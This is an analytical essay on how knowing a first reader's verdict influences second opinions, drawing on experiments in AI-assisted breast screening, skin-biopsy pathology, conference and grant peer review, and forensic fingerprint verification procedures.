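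Second readers seemed to correct the first reader more often when they were told who had made the marks, in 19.1% of cases compared with 13.6%. Sossavi and colleagues define these figures as the share of the first readers' errors that the second readers corrected, but their table contains 446 errors and 213 corrections, which would be 48%. The percentages are therefore better evidence that disclosure increased corrections than of the size of the increase.

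The scepticism also led second readers to dismiss cancers. In 13 readings, the second reader removed a mark that the AI had correctly placed on a cancer. No second reader dismissed a cancer that a human colleague had marked. The radiologist knew that the marks were the AI's in seven of the 13 readings and did not know in the other six, so distrust of machines cannot be the whole explanation. Most of the tumours were small masses or faint asymmetries, and the AI's many false alarms may have made its correct marks easier to dismiss.

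In this experiment, nobody reviewed disagreements after the second reader had decided. Under the Dutch study's rule, which required a recall by only one reader, all 13 cancers would have led to a recall. So would 193 false alarms, from both AI and human first readers, that the second readers had correctly removed. A third reader could have reviewed these cases, but would have had to find the 13 cancers among more than 200 disputed readings.

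## Second opinions on skin biopsies

Experts disagree about biopsies of pigmented skin lesions, whereas in breast screening a biopsy usually shows which reader was right. A pathologist examines thin slices of the lesion under a microscope and decides whether it is a harmless mole, a melanoma or something in between. Second opinions often come from dermatopathologists, who specialise in skin.

Moles and melanomas are hard to tell apart because the features that separate them vary by degree. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) lists several of these features, including the lesion's size, its symmetry and how abnormal its cell nuclei look. None has an objective cutoff, so each pathologist has to decide how much abnormality is enough to diagnose melanoma.

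Researchers in this field use a five-class scale, MPATH-Dx, which groups the many diagnostic terms by recommended treatment. The last column of the table shows how often pathologists in an earlier study chose the same class again when they reread a case on their own.

| Class | Typical diagnosis | Suggested treatment | Same class on second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | None | 77% |
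| II | Moderately abnormal mole | Remove a further margin of less than 5 mm | 35% |
| III | Severely abnormal mole, or melanoma confined to the outer layer of skin | Remove a further 5 mm to 1 cm | 60% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | Remove at least 1 cm | 63% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | Remove at least 1 cm and consider further tests or drugs | 83% |

The study deliberately included many difficult biopsies. Piepkorn and colleagues cite an estimate that, in ordinary practice, about 15% of biopsied pigmented lesions fall in the range where diagnosis is unreliable.

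### A randomised trial with real diagnoses

In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022) tested how much a colleague's diagnosis changes a second opinion. They gave each of 149 dermatopathologists one of five sets of 18 biopsies, 90 cases in all. In the first phase, the participants classified the biopsies without seeing any earlier diagnosis.

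At least 12 months later, the participants received the same slides again. According to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*, the researchers did not tell them that they had seen the slides before. For a random selection of cases, the participants also saw another dermatopathologist's diagnosis, which was randomly assigned to be in a more severe or a less severe class than their own first reading. For the remaining cases, the researchers told them that no earlier diagnosis was available. The two phases produced 5,322 of a possible 5,364 readings.

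The fingerprint experiments had relied on a false story or made-up worksheets. In this trial, the diagnoses were genuine ones by qualified colleagues.

The cases without an earlier diagnosis served as the control group. Pathologists often change their own readings unprompted, and one who first puts a biopsy in class II will probably choose a different class the next time. Without the control cases, the researchers would have mistaken many of these changes for a colleague's influence. They also adjusted for the class of the first reading, since a biopsy in class I can only move up and one in class V can only move down.

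Participants who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe diagnosis themselves as those who saw none (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73). Those who saw a less severe diagnosis were 1.38 times as likely to move to a less severe one (1.19 to 1.59). These ratios imply that about two thirds of the upward moves and nearly three quarters of the downward ones would have happened without seeing the earlier diagnosis. The difference between the two ratios is small enough to be due to chance, though Elmore told The Hospitalist (2022), a trade publication, that the larger upward effect fits doctors' concern about missing something.

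The influence in everyday work could be larger or smaller than in the trial. According to AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022), the researchers think they underestimated it because some participants may have kept notes from the first phase, all were highly trained, and people may be harder to influence in a test. Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, suggests in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that the effects may have been so large because the biopsies were unusually difficult, but adds that difficult cases most need a second opinion.

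### Whether the influence made diagnoses worse

Elmore said in Healio's *Second opinions often influenced by first diagnosis* (2022) that the most alarming result was that pathologists were "swayed away from an initial correct diagnosis". A diagnosis counted as correct if it was in the same class as the consensus of three expert pathologists. For the most ambiguous lesions, only years of follow-up or perhaps detailed genetic testing could establish the true diagnosis.

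The Hospitalist breaks down the results by whether the first reading was correct. After seeing a more severe diagnosis, participants were 1.96 times as likely to change a correct reading to a more severe one as when they saw no earlier diagnosis. For incorrect readings, the ratio was 1.46. For changes to a less severe reading, the ratios were 1.37 when the first reading was correct and 1.32 when it was incorrect.

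The ratio of 1.96 does not show that correct readings were easier to change. They may have been more stable to begin with, and the same absolute increase produces a larger ratio when the starting rate is low. If 15% of correct readings and 30% of incorrect ones would have moved up unprompted, the two ratios would raise these rates to 29% and 44%, an increase of about 14 percentage points in both cases.

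To tell whether the influence did more harm than good, we would need to know how often it moved participants to the correct class, which the trial's abstract does not report. The ratios for incorrect first readings do not show this, because a pathologist who moves up from an incorrect reading may reach the correct class, overshoot it or move further away from it.

The trial's design also made harm more likely than it would be in practice. The colleague's diagnosis always differed from the participant's first reading, so whenever that reading was correct, the colleague's diagnosis was wrong and could only reduce accuracy. On similar biopsies, dermatopathologists working alone choose the correct class about 65% of the time. If the participants did equally well in the first phase, the diagnoses they saw later were correct at most about 35% of the time, compared with about 65% for a randomly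 chosen colleague's. The participants could not have known this, so they may have reasonably given the colleague's opinion the weight it would normally deserve and still made worse diagnoses.

A companion study avoided this problem by showing pathologists whatever diagnosis an earlier colleague had made, right or wrong. *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of diagnosing 100 biopsies: a single dermatopathologist, three working independently, and three working in sequence, with the second and third knowing the earlier diagnoses. Each trio's final diagnosis was the one at least two members shared or, if all three differed, the middle one.

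A single dermatopathologist was correct 65.3% of the time. With three, the figure was 69.2% under blind reading and 69.9% under non-blind reading. Blinding also made no clear difference for the 45 hardest biopsies, or when the researchers merged the five classes into three. The study did not randomise pathologists to blind or non-blind reading, and its sample is too small to rule out a difference of a few percentage points in either direction. It is still the best evidence on accuracy in this field, and it does not support the view that knowing the first diagnosis makes second opinions worse on average.

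Knowing the earlier diagnoses made the pathologists agree more. All three chose the same class 59.8% of the time when non-blind and 49.9% when blind. The published breakdown implies that any two members of a trio disagreed, on average, about 28% of the time when non-blind and 37% when blind. These figures give a conformity rate of about 0.22, much closer to the 0.15 for English readers after a recall than to the 0.70 for Dutch firearms examiners.

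Blind and non-blind reading led to almost the same number of wrong diagnoses, but with non-blind reading, fewer of them came with a dissenting opinion that might prompt someone to look again. When the final diagnosis was wrong, all three pathologists had agreed on it 29.9% of the time if they were non-blind and 19.0% if they were blind. That works out to about 90 unanimous wrong diagnoses per 1,000 non-blind trios and 59 per 1,000 blind trios.

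One of the 100 biopsies was a class V melanoma. Of its 16 non-blind trios of pathologists, seven arrived at class III or lower, and in two of those seven all three pathologists agreed on class III. Third reviewers rated their confidence 0.56 points higher on a six-point scale when they agreed with both earlier diagnoses than when there was any disagreement. Nearly 90% of all confidence ratings fell between 4 and 6.

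### Pathologists who said they were not influenced

Before the trial, the researchers asked participants how much a first diagnosis influenced their second opinions. According to The Hospitalist, 69% said "somewhat" and 31% said not at all. Healio reports that none said they were greatly influenced.

Participants who said they were not at all influenced also moved towards the colleague's diagnosis. Their shifts to less severe diagnoses were almost the same as everyone else's. They were 1.29 times as likely to shift to a more severe diagnosis after seeing one, compared with 1.64 times for those who admitted some influence, but this difference could have been due to chance. Only about 46 participants said they were not influenced, too few to rule out that they were somewhat more resistant than the others.

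Their claim may also have been more accurate about their ordinary work, which the survey asked about. Kerr and colleagues report that 77% of the pathologists in this research usually read the first diagnosis after looking at the slides but before finalising their own, and 11% only after finalising it. A pathologist who has already formed an opinion may be harder to sway. Still, the result is another reason to discount the assurances about Massey in the Mayfield case.

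### The case for keeping the first report

Elmore and her colleagues advise blinding second opinions if the aim is an independent diagnosis. But in the survey that Kerr and colleagues report, 85% of pathologists preferred to receive the first pathologist's diagnosis. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, told The Hospitalist that the first report sometimes contains critical information, and that whether to read it should depend on the case.

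Guo's objection is strongest for the clinical information in the report, such as the patient's history or the lesion's appearance on the skin. This information is relevant to the task in a way that the first diagnosis is not. In *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis*, a panel of pathologists agreed completely on 36 of 99 cases from the slides alone and on 51 once they had clinical information, though greater agreement need not mean greater accuracy. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* describes a melanoma unit where specialists changed five of 121 diagnoses from benign mole to melanoma. In those cases, dermoscopy, a magnified view of the skin surface, had already suggested an atypical lesion.

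A laboratory can pass on this information and still hide the diagnosis. But the information may include the referring dermatologist's suspicion of melanoma, which is itself a kind of first answer. Pathologists often reject such suspicions, however. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, local pathologists disagreed with the dermatologist's impression in 221 of 792 cases, and in 134 of those they ruled out a melanoma that the dermatologist had suspected.

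The first pathologist's reasoning can also be useful, for instance if it points to a small area of abnormal cells that the second pathologist has overlooked. Kerr and colleagues therefore suggest a blind review first, followed by a discussion if the two diagnoses differ. In The Hospitalist, Elmore similarly wants second pathologists to examine the biopsy without the first report "at least initially".

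Writing down a diagnosis before reading their colleague's would be a small change for the 77% of pathologists who already look at the slides first. The main drawback would be more disagreements to discuss, about eight more per 100 biopsies at the rates in Kerr and colleagues' study. The increase would be smaller in routine work, where most biopsies are easier to diagnose. The benefit would be a record of whether the second pathologist reached the same diagnosis independently.

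### What independent opinions cannot repair

In the study by Piepkorn and colleagues, even fully independent second opinions corrected few errors. Each of 187 pathologists, 74 of them dermatopathologists, read 48 biopsies from a pool of 240 without knowing anyone else's diagnosis. A computer then combined the readings into every possible sequence of three pathologists and determined each final diagnosis by the same rule Kerr and colleagues used.

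Pathologists working alone chose a different class from the expert panel 47.9% of the time. Second and third opinions reduced this only to 44.8%. They cut the share of diagnoses that were too severe from 6.3% to 3.1%, but the share that were not severe enough barely changed, from 41.6% to 41.7%.

Taking the majority of several opinions corrects errors that only a minority of pathologists make, but confirms errors that most of them make. Single pathologists chose too low a class for moderately abnormal moles (class II) 62.8% of the time, and second and third opinions raised this to 65.8%. For thicker melanomas (class V), the extra opinions lowered the error rate only from 27.9% to 26.0%. If pathologists had been equally likely to misread every class V biopsy, three independent opinions would have cut the rate to about 19%. The actual reduction was smaller because some of these biopsies were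 misread by many pathologists and others by hardly any.

The choice of second reader mattered more than the number of readers. A general pathologist reading alone had an error rate of 52.8%. Adding two more general pathologists reduced it to 50.1%, whereas adding two dermatopathologists reduced it to 40.7%, about the same as a dermatopathologist alone (40.5%). Piepkorn and colleagues think it impractical to get a second opinion on every biopsy. Getting one only when the first pathologist wanted it, in 43% of readings, gave most of the benefit, with an error rate of 45.5%.

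All these error rates depend on the expert panel's thresholds for each diagnosis. If the panel diagnosed melanoma more readily than most pathologists do, some of the "errors" are differences in threshold. Thresholds also change over time. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists re-examined 20-year-old biopsies without knowing the original diagnoses. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions originally classified as abnormal moles. Blinding allowed the study to detect this change, but not to determine which generation of pathologists was right.

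## Reviewers of papers and grants who know an earlier verdict

Peer reviewers' judgements are even harder to check than pathologists'. No biopsy or expert panel can establish whether a journal should have published a paper or a funder should have paid for a project, and reviewers who judge the same submission separately often disagree. Researchers therefore cannot count a reviewer's errors, but they can decide at random what the reviewer learns about earlier verdicts and measure how much the scores change. Such experiments are scarce. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review revised in January 2026, Boudreau describes causal research on peer review as limited.

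Several of the experiments involved large machine-learning conferences, which rank with the leading journals in computer science. Typically, three or four reviewers separately score each paper. The authors reply to the reviews, and the reviewers read one another's reviews and discuss the paper online. An area chair, whose role resembles a journal editor's, helps decide whether to accept it. A reviewer may learn of an earlier verdict before reading the paper, after scoring it or during the discussion.

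### A rejection by another conference

Authors often resubmit a rejected paper to another conference, and some conferences require them to disclose the rejection. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, required them to declare what they had changed, and IJCAI required them to attach the earlier reviews in full. These rules are meant to save reviewers work.

Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Prior and Prejudice*, tested how learning of a paper's earlier rejection affects novice reviewers. They invited master's students and junior PhD students, mostly from five leading American universities, to review one paper each. Those who wrote good reviews could join the reviewer pool of ICML 2020, a major machine-learning conference. The participants did not know that the exercise was also an experiment. Each of the 19 papers had a short checklist on its first page, and for a random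 half of the reviewers the checklist included an extra item stating that NeurIPS had rejected the paper in 2019.

Among the 133 reviewers who completed the task, those who had read about a rejection scored the same papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than those who had not (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). On five-point scales, they gave lower marks for quality (by 0.46), clarity (0.44) and significance (0.36). The 0.21-point drop in originality marks could have been due to chance, and the reviewers' stated confidence did not change.

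A difference of this size can decide whether a conference accepts a paper. At ICML 2012, papers with an average score of 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as papers with 2.33, though the higher-scoring papers may also have been better. When a paper has three reviewers, one of them can create that gap by lowering their score by one point.

Stelmakh and colleagues call the effect "resubmission bias", but a rejection is also evidence about a paper, as in Bikhchandani and colleagues' referee example. An example with invented numbers shows how much a reviewer could reasonably mark a paper down for it. Suppose that 30% of submissions deserve acceptance, and that reviewers give these an average of 7 points and the others 4. If the first conference accepts half of the deserving papers and 15% of the rest, a rejection lowers the chance that a paper is deserving from 30% to 20%,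 which justifies taking off 0.3 points. If the conference is much more accurate, accepting 70% of the deserving papers and 5% of the rest, a rejection justifies taking off 0.54. A reviewer who has also read the paper has better evidence and should take off less.

The measured drop of 0.78 looks too large by this standard. But its confidence interval includes both 0.3 and 0.54, so the experiment cannot rule out that the reviewers discounted the papers sensibly.

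The marks for clarity are better evidence of bias, because reviewers can judge clarity from the text alone and both groups read the same text. Either knowing about the rejection made the writing seem worse, which is expectation bias, or the reviewers let a low opinion of the paper affect every mark.

Knowing about the rejection may also have made the reviews less useful. When the organisers chose whom to invite to the ICML pool, they judged the written comments without the scores. They invited 47% of the reviewers who had not been told of a rejection and 31% of those who had, but the difference could be due to chance.

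More experienced reviewers may react differently, but many reviewers are novices. Graduate students made up a third of the reviewers at NeurIPS in 2016. Stelmakh and colleagues suggest hiding a paper's history from reviewers until they have formed their own opinion. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, showed this history only to senior committee members in 2019.

### Other reviewers' scores

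In many grant competitions, reviewers learn one another's scores after giving their own. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues report an experiment on this stage of review in *Social Influence among Experts* and in a Harvard working paper, *Do experts listen to other experts?* (2019). In the experiment, 277 faculty members from seven American medical schools assessed 47 short proposals to solve health problems by computer analysis, all submitted to a real competition.

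After scoring a proposal from 1 to 8, most reviewers saw a range of scores that supposedly came from other, anonymous reviewers. The researchers had made up this range so that it was entirely above or below the reviewer's own score. The reviewer could then change her score. To protect the applicants, only the original scores counted towards the awards.

Reviewers changed their scores 47% of the time, and all but one of the changes were towards the invented scores they were shown. In the control group, reviewers could also change their scores but saw no others, and none did so in 30 reviews. The invented scores contained no information about the proposals, so the changes could not have reflected real differences in quality. Pressure from colleagues is also unlikely to explain them, because the reviewers were anonymous to one another.

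Nearly nine in ten changes were by a single point. Across all reviews, scores moved by an average of about half a point towards other scores that were two to three points away. If those other scores had been genuine, reviewers should have moved further. For example, if two equally able colleagues both score a proposal 2.5 points lower than a reviewer does, the best estimate is the average of the three scores, about 1.7 points below the reviewer's own. Teplitskiy and colleagues also concluded that reviewers overvalued their own opinions.

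Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education, in *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'*, that it is generally good for reviewers to take other experts' opinions into account, but he was concerned that some groups did so more than others. Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most highly cited reviewers about 24 points less often than the rest. High-status reviewers therefore had more influence on the final scores, as high-status examiners did in the Dutch firearms laboratory. It made no difference whether the other scores supposedly came from the reviewer's own discipline.

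### Whether low scores carry more weight

Reviewers in this competition lowered very high scores 64% of the time but raised very low ones only 24% of the time. If that pattern holds generally, sharing scores favours safe proposals that nobody dislikes over risky ones that divide opinion.

However, the researchers could not randomise whether reviewers at the ends of the scale saw higher or lower scores, because a reviewer who had given the top mark, for example, could only see lower ones. A reviewer who gives the bottom mark may have found a flaw that justifies it whatever her colleagues think, so keeping her score need not be a bias. For scores in the middle, where the direction was random, reviewers changed their scores about equally often in both directions (50% and 48%).

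*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined these data with a second experiment, in which 92 evaluators assessed 50 proposals for research on microbes in the human body. The stakes were higher, with five awards of up to $50,000 instead of prizes of $1,000 or less. This time the invented scores were low, medium or high regardless of the evaluator's own score.

The table shows how much reviewers changed their scores after seeing lower or higher ones, compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own. The last three rows include only original scores in the middle of the scale.

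| Reviews compared | Change after lower scores | Change after higher scores | Difference in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 723 reviews | −0.76 | +0.45 | 0.31 |
| 430 reviews with middle scores | −0.63 | +0.56 | 0.06 |
| Middle scores, adjusted for the exact original score | −0.66 | +0.50 | 0.16 |
| Middle scores, comparing reviews by the same person | −0.91 | +0.51 | 0.40 |

Lane and colleagues regard these results as robust support for a negativity bias. The first row shows a clear difference, but it includes the extreme scores, for which the comparison is unfair. Among the middle scores, lower scores had the larger effect in all three comparisons, but by a rough calculation from the published standard errors, chance could explain each difference. The evidence for an asymmetry is therefore suggestive at best. The first experiment contributed more than half of the reviews, so the work of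 Teplitskiy and colleagues is not independent confirmation.

The evaluators' written explanations suggest how a negativity bias could arise. In the second experiment, 85% of the comments evaluators wrote after seeing scores lower than their own were about the merits of the proposal, compared with 74% after higher scores and 62% after similar ones. Many of the other comments expressed confidence in the original score or noted that it matched everyone else's. One evaluator who had given a proposal 5 points saw scores of 1 to 3, lowered the score to 3 and explained that the applicants had not controlled for a major influence on gut bacteria.

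That criticism may have been correct. But the low scores were invented and the proposals had not changed, so evaluators found more faults because they went back to look for them. If evaluators who see high scores do not search as thoroughly for strengths, sharing scores will lower the average even when every criticism is valid. Lane and colleagues suggest that scientists associate criticism with expertise, so a colleague who gives a low score seems to have read more carefully.

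An experiment must include both earlier rejections and earlier successes to show whether the two affect reviewers differently. In *Prior and Prejudice*, no reviewer learned that another conference had praised the paper, so the experiment cannot settle this question.

### The first speaker in a discussion

Discussion gives reviewers arguments as well as scores, and the first person to speak may set its direction. Herding occurs when the others follow that person instead of relying on their own information. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) tested for herding at ICML 2020, with 1,544 papers and 2,797 reviewers, in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*. They chose papers that seemed borderline and had divided the reviewers, because herding should matter most for these.

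For a random half of the papers, the organisers asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most negative one to contribute. For the other half, they reversed the order. Asking both reviewers kept the mix of participants similar in the two groups, so the main difference was who spoke first. None of the reviewers knew about the experiment.

The requests were followed often enough for a fair test. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first group and 9% in the second, while the most negative reviewer opened 15% in the first and 59% in the second. The opening speakers' original scores averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on the conference's six-point scale.

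The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the group where positive reviewers were asked to start and 25% in the other group. Herding would have produced the opposite pattern, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points fewer acceptances with a positive start to 1 point more, so any advantage from a positive opening was probably very small. The requests changed the opening speaker in fewer than half of the discussions, so the effect of the speaker could be about twice as large, but that would still be an advantage of only about 2 points. The reviewers' average scores after discussion were almost identical in the two groups.

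This is strong evidence that speaking order hardly matters at such a conference, but not that reviewers ignore one another. Before the discussion began, every reviewer had submitted a review and could read the others, so the first speaker's view was no surprise. Speaking order might matter more in a committee whose members arrive without written opinions. The trial's 2020 preprint cites earlier laboratory studies in which the first proposal predicted the group's decision, but in some of those studies the first speakers had volunteered. Volunteers may be more assertive, and might have prevailed even if they had spoken last.

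The ICML figures also do not suggest that low scores sway other reviewers more than high scores do. Opening speakers in the positive group lowered their scores by 0.10 on average, and those in the negative group raised theirs by 0.20. The negative speakers had started further from the overall average of 3.52, so they moved about a quarter of the way towards it, compared with about a fifth for the positive speakers. The average score across all reviewers rose by 0.01. If low scores had pulled the others down more than high scores pulled them up, the average should have fallen, unless the authors' replies to the reviews compensated.

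Organisers can also keep reviewers anonymous to each other. In *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024), reviewers at another conference discussed papers either anonymously or under their names. The differences were small but favoured anonymity. Anonymity protects against deference to a senior colleague, but reviewers still learn that colleague's verdict.

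### Earlier reviews published online

F1000Research, an open-access publishing platform, posts each review beside the article almost as soon as it arrives, so a second reviewer can read the first review, and see who wrote it, before finishing her own. Allen, Papas and colleagues examined more than four years of these reviews in *Does the use of open, non-anonymous peer review in scholarly publishing introduce bias?* (2020) and found insufficient evidence that seeing an earlier review and its author's name encourages reviewers to conform.

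F1000's *Open to influence* describes an earlier analysis of articles from July 2012 to February 2017. It was based on the idea that the longer the first review has been online, the more likely the second reviewer is to have read it. If reviewers conform, agreement should therefore increase with the time between the two reviews, but it hardly changed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.33 for the two reviewers and 0.28 for a control group.

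If both groups approved a similar share of articles, these values imply that reviewers disagreed about 33% of the time, compared with roughly 36% in the control group. If the control group's second reviewers were effectively blind, the conformity rate was about 0.07, close to the overall rate in English breast screening and far below the 0.70 for Dutch firearms examiners.

This null result is weaker evidence than the one from ICML. Nobody randomised which reviewers could see an earlier review, and some who could may never have looked. The publisher was also studying its own system. But the analysis covers reviewers doing their ordinary work with real earlier reviews, and it does not support the concern that open reviewing leads second reviewers to copy the first.

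### Sticking to one's own first score

After the authors reply, reviewers often leave their scores unchanged. At NeurIPS in 2016, reviewers changed their scores in only about 10% of reviews. Authors complain that reviewers are anchored to their first opinion, but the replies may have been unconvincing.

To separate these explanations, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, needed new information that clearly improved a paper and did not depend on its authors' persuasiveness. They wrote a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated graph. Of the 108 participants, all PhD students or PhD holders in computing fields, half saw the working animation. The others saw only its first frame, which made the result look much weaker. After they scored the paper, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page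 and let them revise their scores. Because the paper's authors had not caused the fault, reviewers had no reason to penalise them for it.

The table compares the average scores. Without anchoring, the revised scores should match those of the participants who saw the animation from the start.

| Score | Frozen graph, first score | Same reviewers, revised score | Working graph from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
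| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Strength of the evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from the control group's on either measure. The frozen graph had clearly lowered the first scores for the strength of the evaluation, which it directly affected. For the revised scores on that measure, the confidence interval excludes a gap as large as the original one, but some anchoring remains possible. For the overall score, the interval includes a gap as large as the original, so the experiment cannot rule out even strong anchoring. Liu and colleagues had planned to analyze only the average overall scores but later changed the analysis. Those averages differed by just 0.13 points, so the original plan would probably have led to the same conclusion.

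Reviewers with low confidence did give lower revised scores than low-confidence reviewers in the control group (5.62 compared with 6.15), but with only 13 people in each group, this difference only justifies testing the question again. Reviewers may also resist a real author's reply more than an experimenter's apology for a broken graph.

Reviewers who anchor to their own first score change it too little when they receive new evidence, so disagreements persist. Deferring to a colleague is the opposite error, in which reviewers change their scores too much and disagreements disappear. A lack of anchoring to one's own score is therefore not evidence of how easily reviewers follow others. Strong attachment to a first score would even protect a reviewer from later influence.

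The experiments by Liu and by Teplitskiy and their colleagues are compatible for the same reason. Liu's reviewers saw a corrected graph, which is a fact about the paper, and their final scores were close to what they would have been without the mistake. Teplitskiy's reviewers saw a colleague's score, an opinion without reasons, and moved only about a fifth of the way towards it. Reviewers who record a score first will therefore not necessarily defend it afterwards, and the editor can see what they thought before they heard from anyone else.

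### What agreement means without a right answer

When the true quality of the work is unknown, we cannot tell from a single panel's scores whether reviewers who converged corrected one another's mistakes or merely compromised. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured a reviewer's accuracy by how far her score was from the average of the others' scores, but a reviewer who alone noticed a fatal error would look inaccurate by that measure.

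A better test is to give the same submission to two panels that discuss it separately. If discussion brings reviewers closer to the truth, the two panels should move closer to each other. In a preprint, Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study of this kind by Hofer and colleagues (2000), in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of hospital care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between pairs. According to Stelmakh and colleagues, studies of grant panels have found the same pattern, and agreement between panels often fell.

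Discussion did not increase agreement between panels, which suggests that it corrected few errors. Greater agreement would not have proved the panels accurate, however, because two panels could share a prejudice against an unfashionable method.

The scores at ICML 2020 show how agreement can rise without any gain in information. Discussion reduced the typical spread of a paper's scores by about a fifth, from 1.12 to 0.89 points in the positive group, while the average barely moved. If an area chair used the spread to estimate the standard error of an average of three scores, she would get about 0.65 points before the discussion and about 0.51 afterwards. The average would look more precise, even though it was still based on the same three readings. The discussion may have given her better arguments for her decision, but she should estimate the uncertainty from the scores given before it.

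None of these experiments compared reviewers who saw a colleague's real review before writing their own with reviewers who saw it only afterwards. A conference could do this by randomising when it reveals the reviews. If it also assigned two separate panels to some papers, it could check whether seeing reviews earlier increased agreement between the panels or only within each one.

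## Laboratory procedures that hide the first conclusion

A colleague's conclusion can reach a crime laboratory examiner through the case file, markings on an image or a conversation in the corridor. This makes it harder to hide than a conference reviewer's score, which a software setting can conceal from other reviewers. Besides blind verification, laboratories can use linear sequential unmasking or a case manager who withholds information from examiners.

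Krane and colleagues proposed the original version of sequential unmasking in a 2008 letter about DNA evidence. A crime-scene sample often contains DNA from several people, and the test results include faint peaks that may be real genetic markers or noise. An analyst who has seen the suspect's profile may accept a doubtful peak because it matches that profile. Under the proposal, she first records which peaks she considers real and what profiles the contributors could have. She then receives the profiles of people whose DNA she would expect to find, such as the victim, and works out what remains before she sees the suspect's profile.

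In *Context Management Toolbox* (2015), Dror, Thompson and colleagues extended sequential unmasking to fingerprints and other comparisons, and called their version linear sequential unmasking. "Linear" means that the examiner works from the evidence to the suspect, not back again. Examiners sometimes have a good reason to go back, since a clear known print can draw attention to a real detail in a blurred one. The method therefore allows changes but restricts them. The examiner records how confident she is in her first reading, and later changes are mainly limited to the parts she was unsure of. In the Mayfield case, a rule like this would have required Green to explain the five markings he changed.

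Many expert decisions involve no suspect's sample. For these, Dror and Kukucka (2021) proposed an expanded version of linear sequential unmasking, in which the expert examines the material itself first and records an initial impression. Other information follows in an order based on how objective and relevant it is and how strongly it could bias the expert. A crime-scene investigator, for example, would look around the scene before hearing what the police think happened, then get the context he needs before collecting evidence. By these criteria, a colleague's conclusion should come last because it is one person's judgement, it is highly suggestive, and the expert can do the task without it.

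A case manager reads the file, talks to the investigators, chooses the items to examine and gives the examiner only the information needed to judge them. This moves some of the risk of bias to the manager, whose choice of items can still reflect the investigators' theory.

| Procedure | What it hides | Who decides | When the examiner finds out | Changing a recorded judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
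| Blind verification | The first examiner's conclusion, notes and markings | The laboratory, by policy or case by case | After recording her own conclusion | Allowed after discussion, with the original kept on file |
| Linear sequential unmasking | The suspect's sample | A fixed order for every case | After recording her reading of the evidence | Restricted, mainly to what she had marked as uncertain |
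| Expanded version | Everything except the material itself | Whoever ranks the information by the three criteria | In stages, with a record at each stage | Allowed if she documents it |
| Case manager | Case details she does not need | The manager | When she needs a detail, or not at all | No rule of its own |

A blind verifier who sees both prints at once can still read features of one into the other, and an examiner who follows linear sequential unmasking may already know a colleague's conclusion. A laboratory can address both problems by having a case manager give the verifier the latent print first, the known print second and the first examiner's conclusion last.

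### One print from first conclusion to report

The Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC), which develops American forensic standards, set out the steps for fingerprints in a 2019 draft, *Best Practice Recommendation for Verification in Friction Ridge Examination*. The draft recommends blind verification when, for example, an examiner searches a database with a print from a window frame and identifies one of the candidates, because a single identification from a database search carries a higher risk of error.

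The verifier receives images of both prints without the first examiner's markings or digital enhancement. She studies the print from the window, decides whether it contains enough detail, and marks the features she relies on. She then checks that the known print is clear enough, compares the two, and records her conclusion. If it matches the first examiner's, the verification is complete. After that she may look at his notes.

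Suppose instead that she records "inconclusive". Her conclusion then conflicts with the first examiner's. Under OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendation for the Resolution of Conflicts in Friction Ridge Examination* (2019), the two examiners start by showing each other what they saw, and nobody may force either of them to agree. If one persuades the other, the file keeps both original conclusions and records who changed their conclusion and when.

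If they still disagree, a manager can bring in a third examiner, who works without knowing either conclusion and must record his own before talking to the others. The first examiner keeps the case if the third agrees with him, and the verifier takes it over if the third agrees with her, so the person who signs the report believes what it says. But OSAC's scale has five conclusions, and the third examiner may choose one that neither colleague chose. The manager can then convene a panel or send the prints to another laboratory without the earlier results. If that does not settle the disagreement, the laboratory reports that its examiners could not agree.

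### How the answer leaks out

Hiding the first conclusion achieves little if the laboratory sends only identifications for verification, because the verifier can infer from the request that a colleague has found a match.

Suppose a laboratory sends a verifier only identifications, and these are as reliable as those in Ulery and colleagues' test. She can start from odds of about 500 to 1 in favour of a match. If she then sees mild evidence against a match, three times as likely for prints from different people as for prints from the same person, the odds are still about 166 to 1 in favour. If the laboratory instead sends her every kind of conclusion, and 60% of the pairs match, the same evidence leaves only a 33% probability of a match. A verifier who receives only identifications would be right to expect a match, but her agreement would add almost nothing to her colleague's conclusion.

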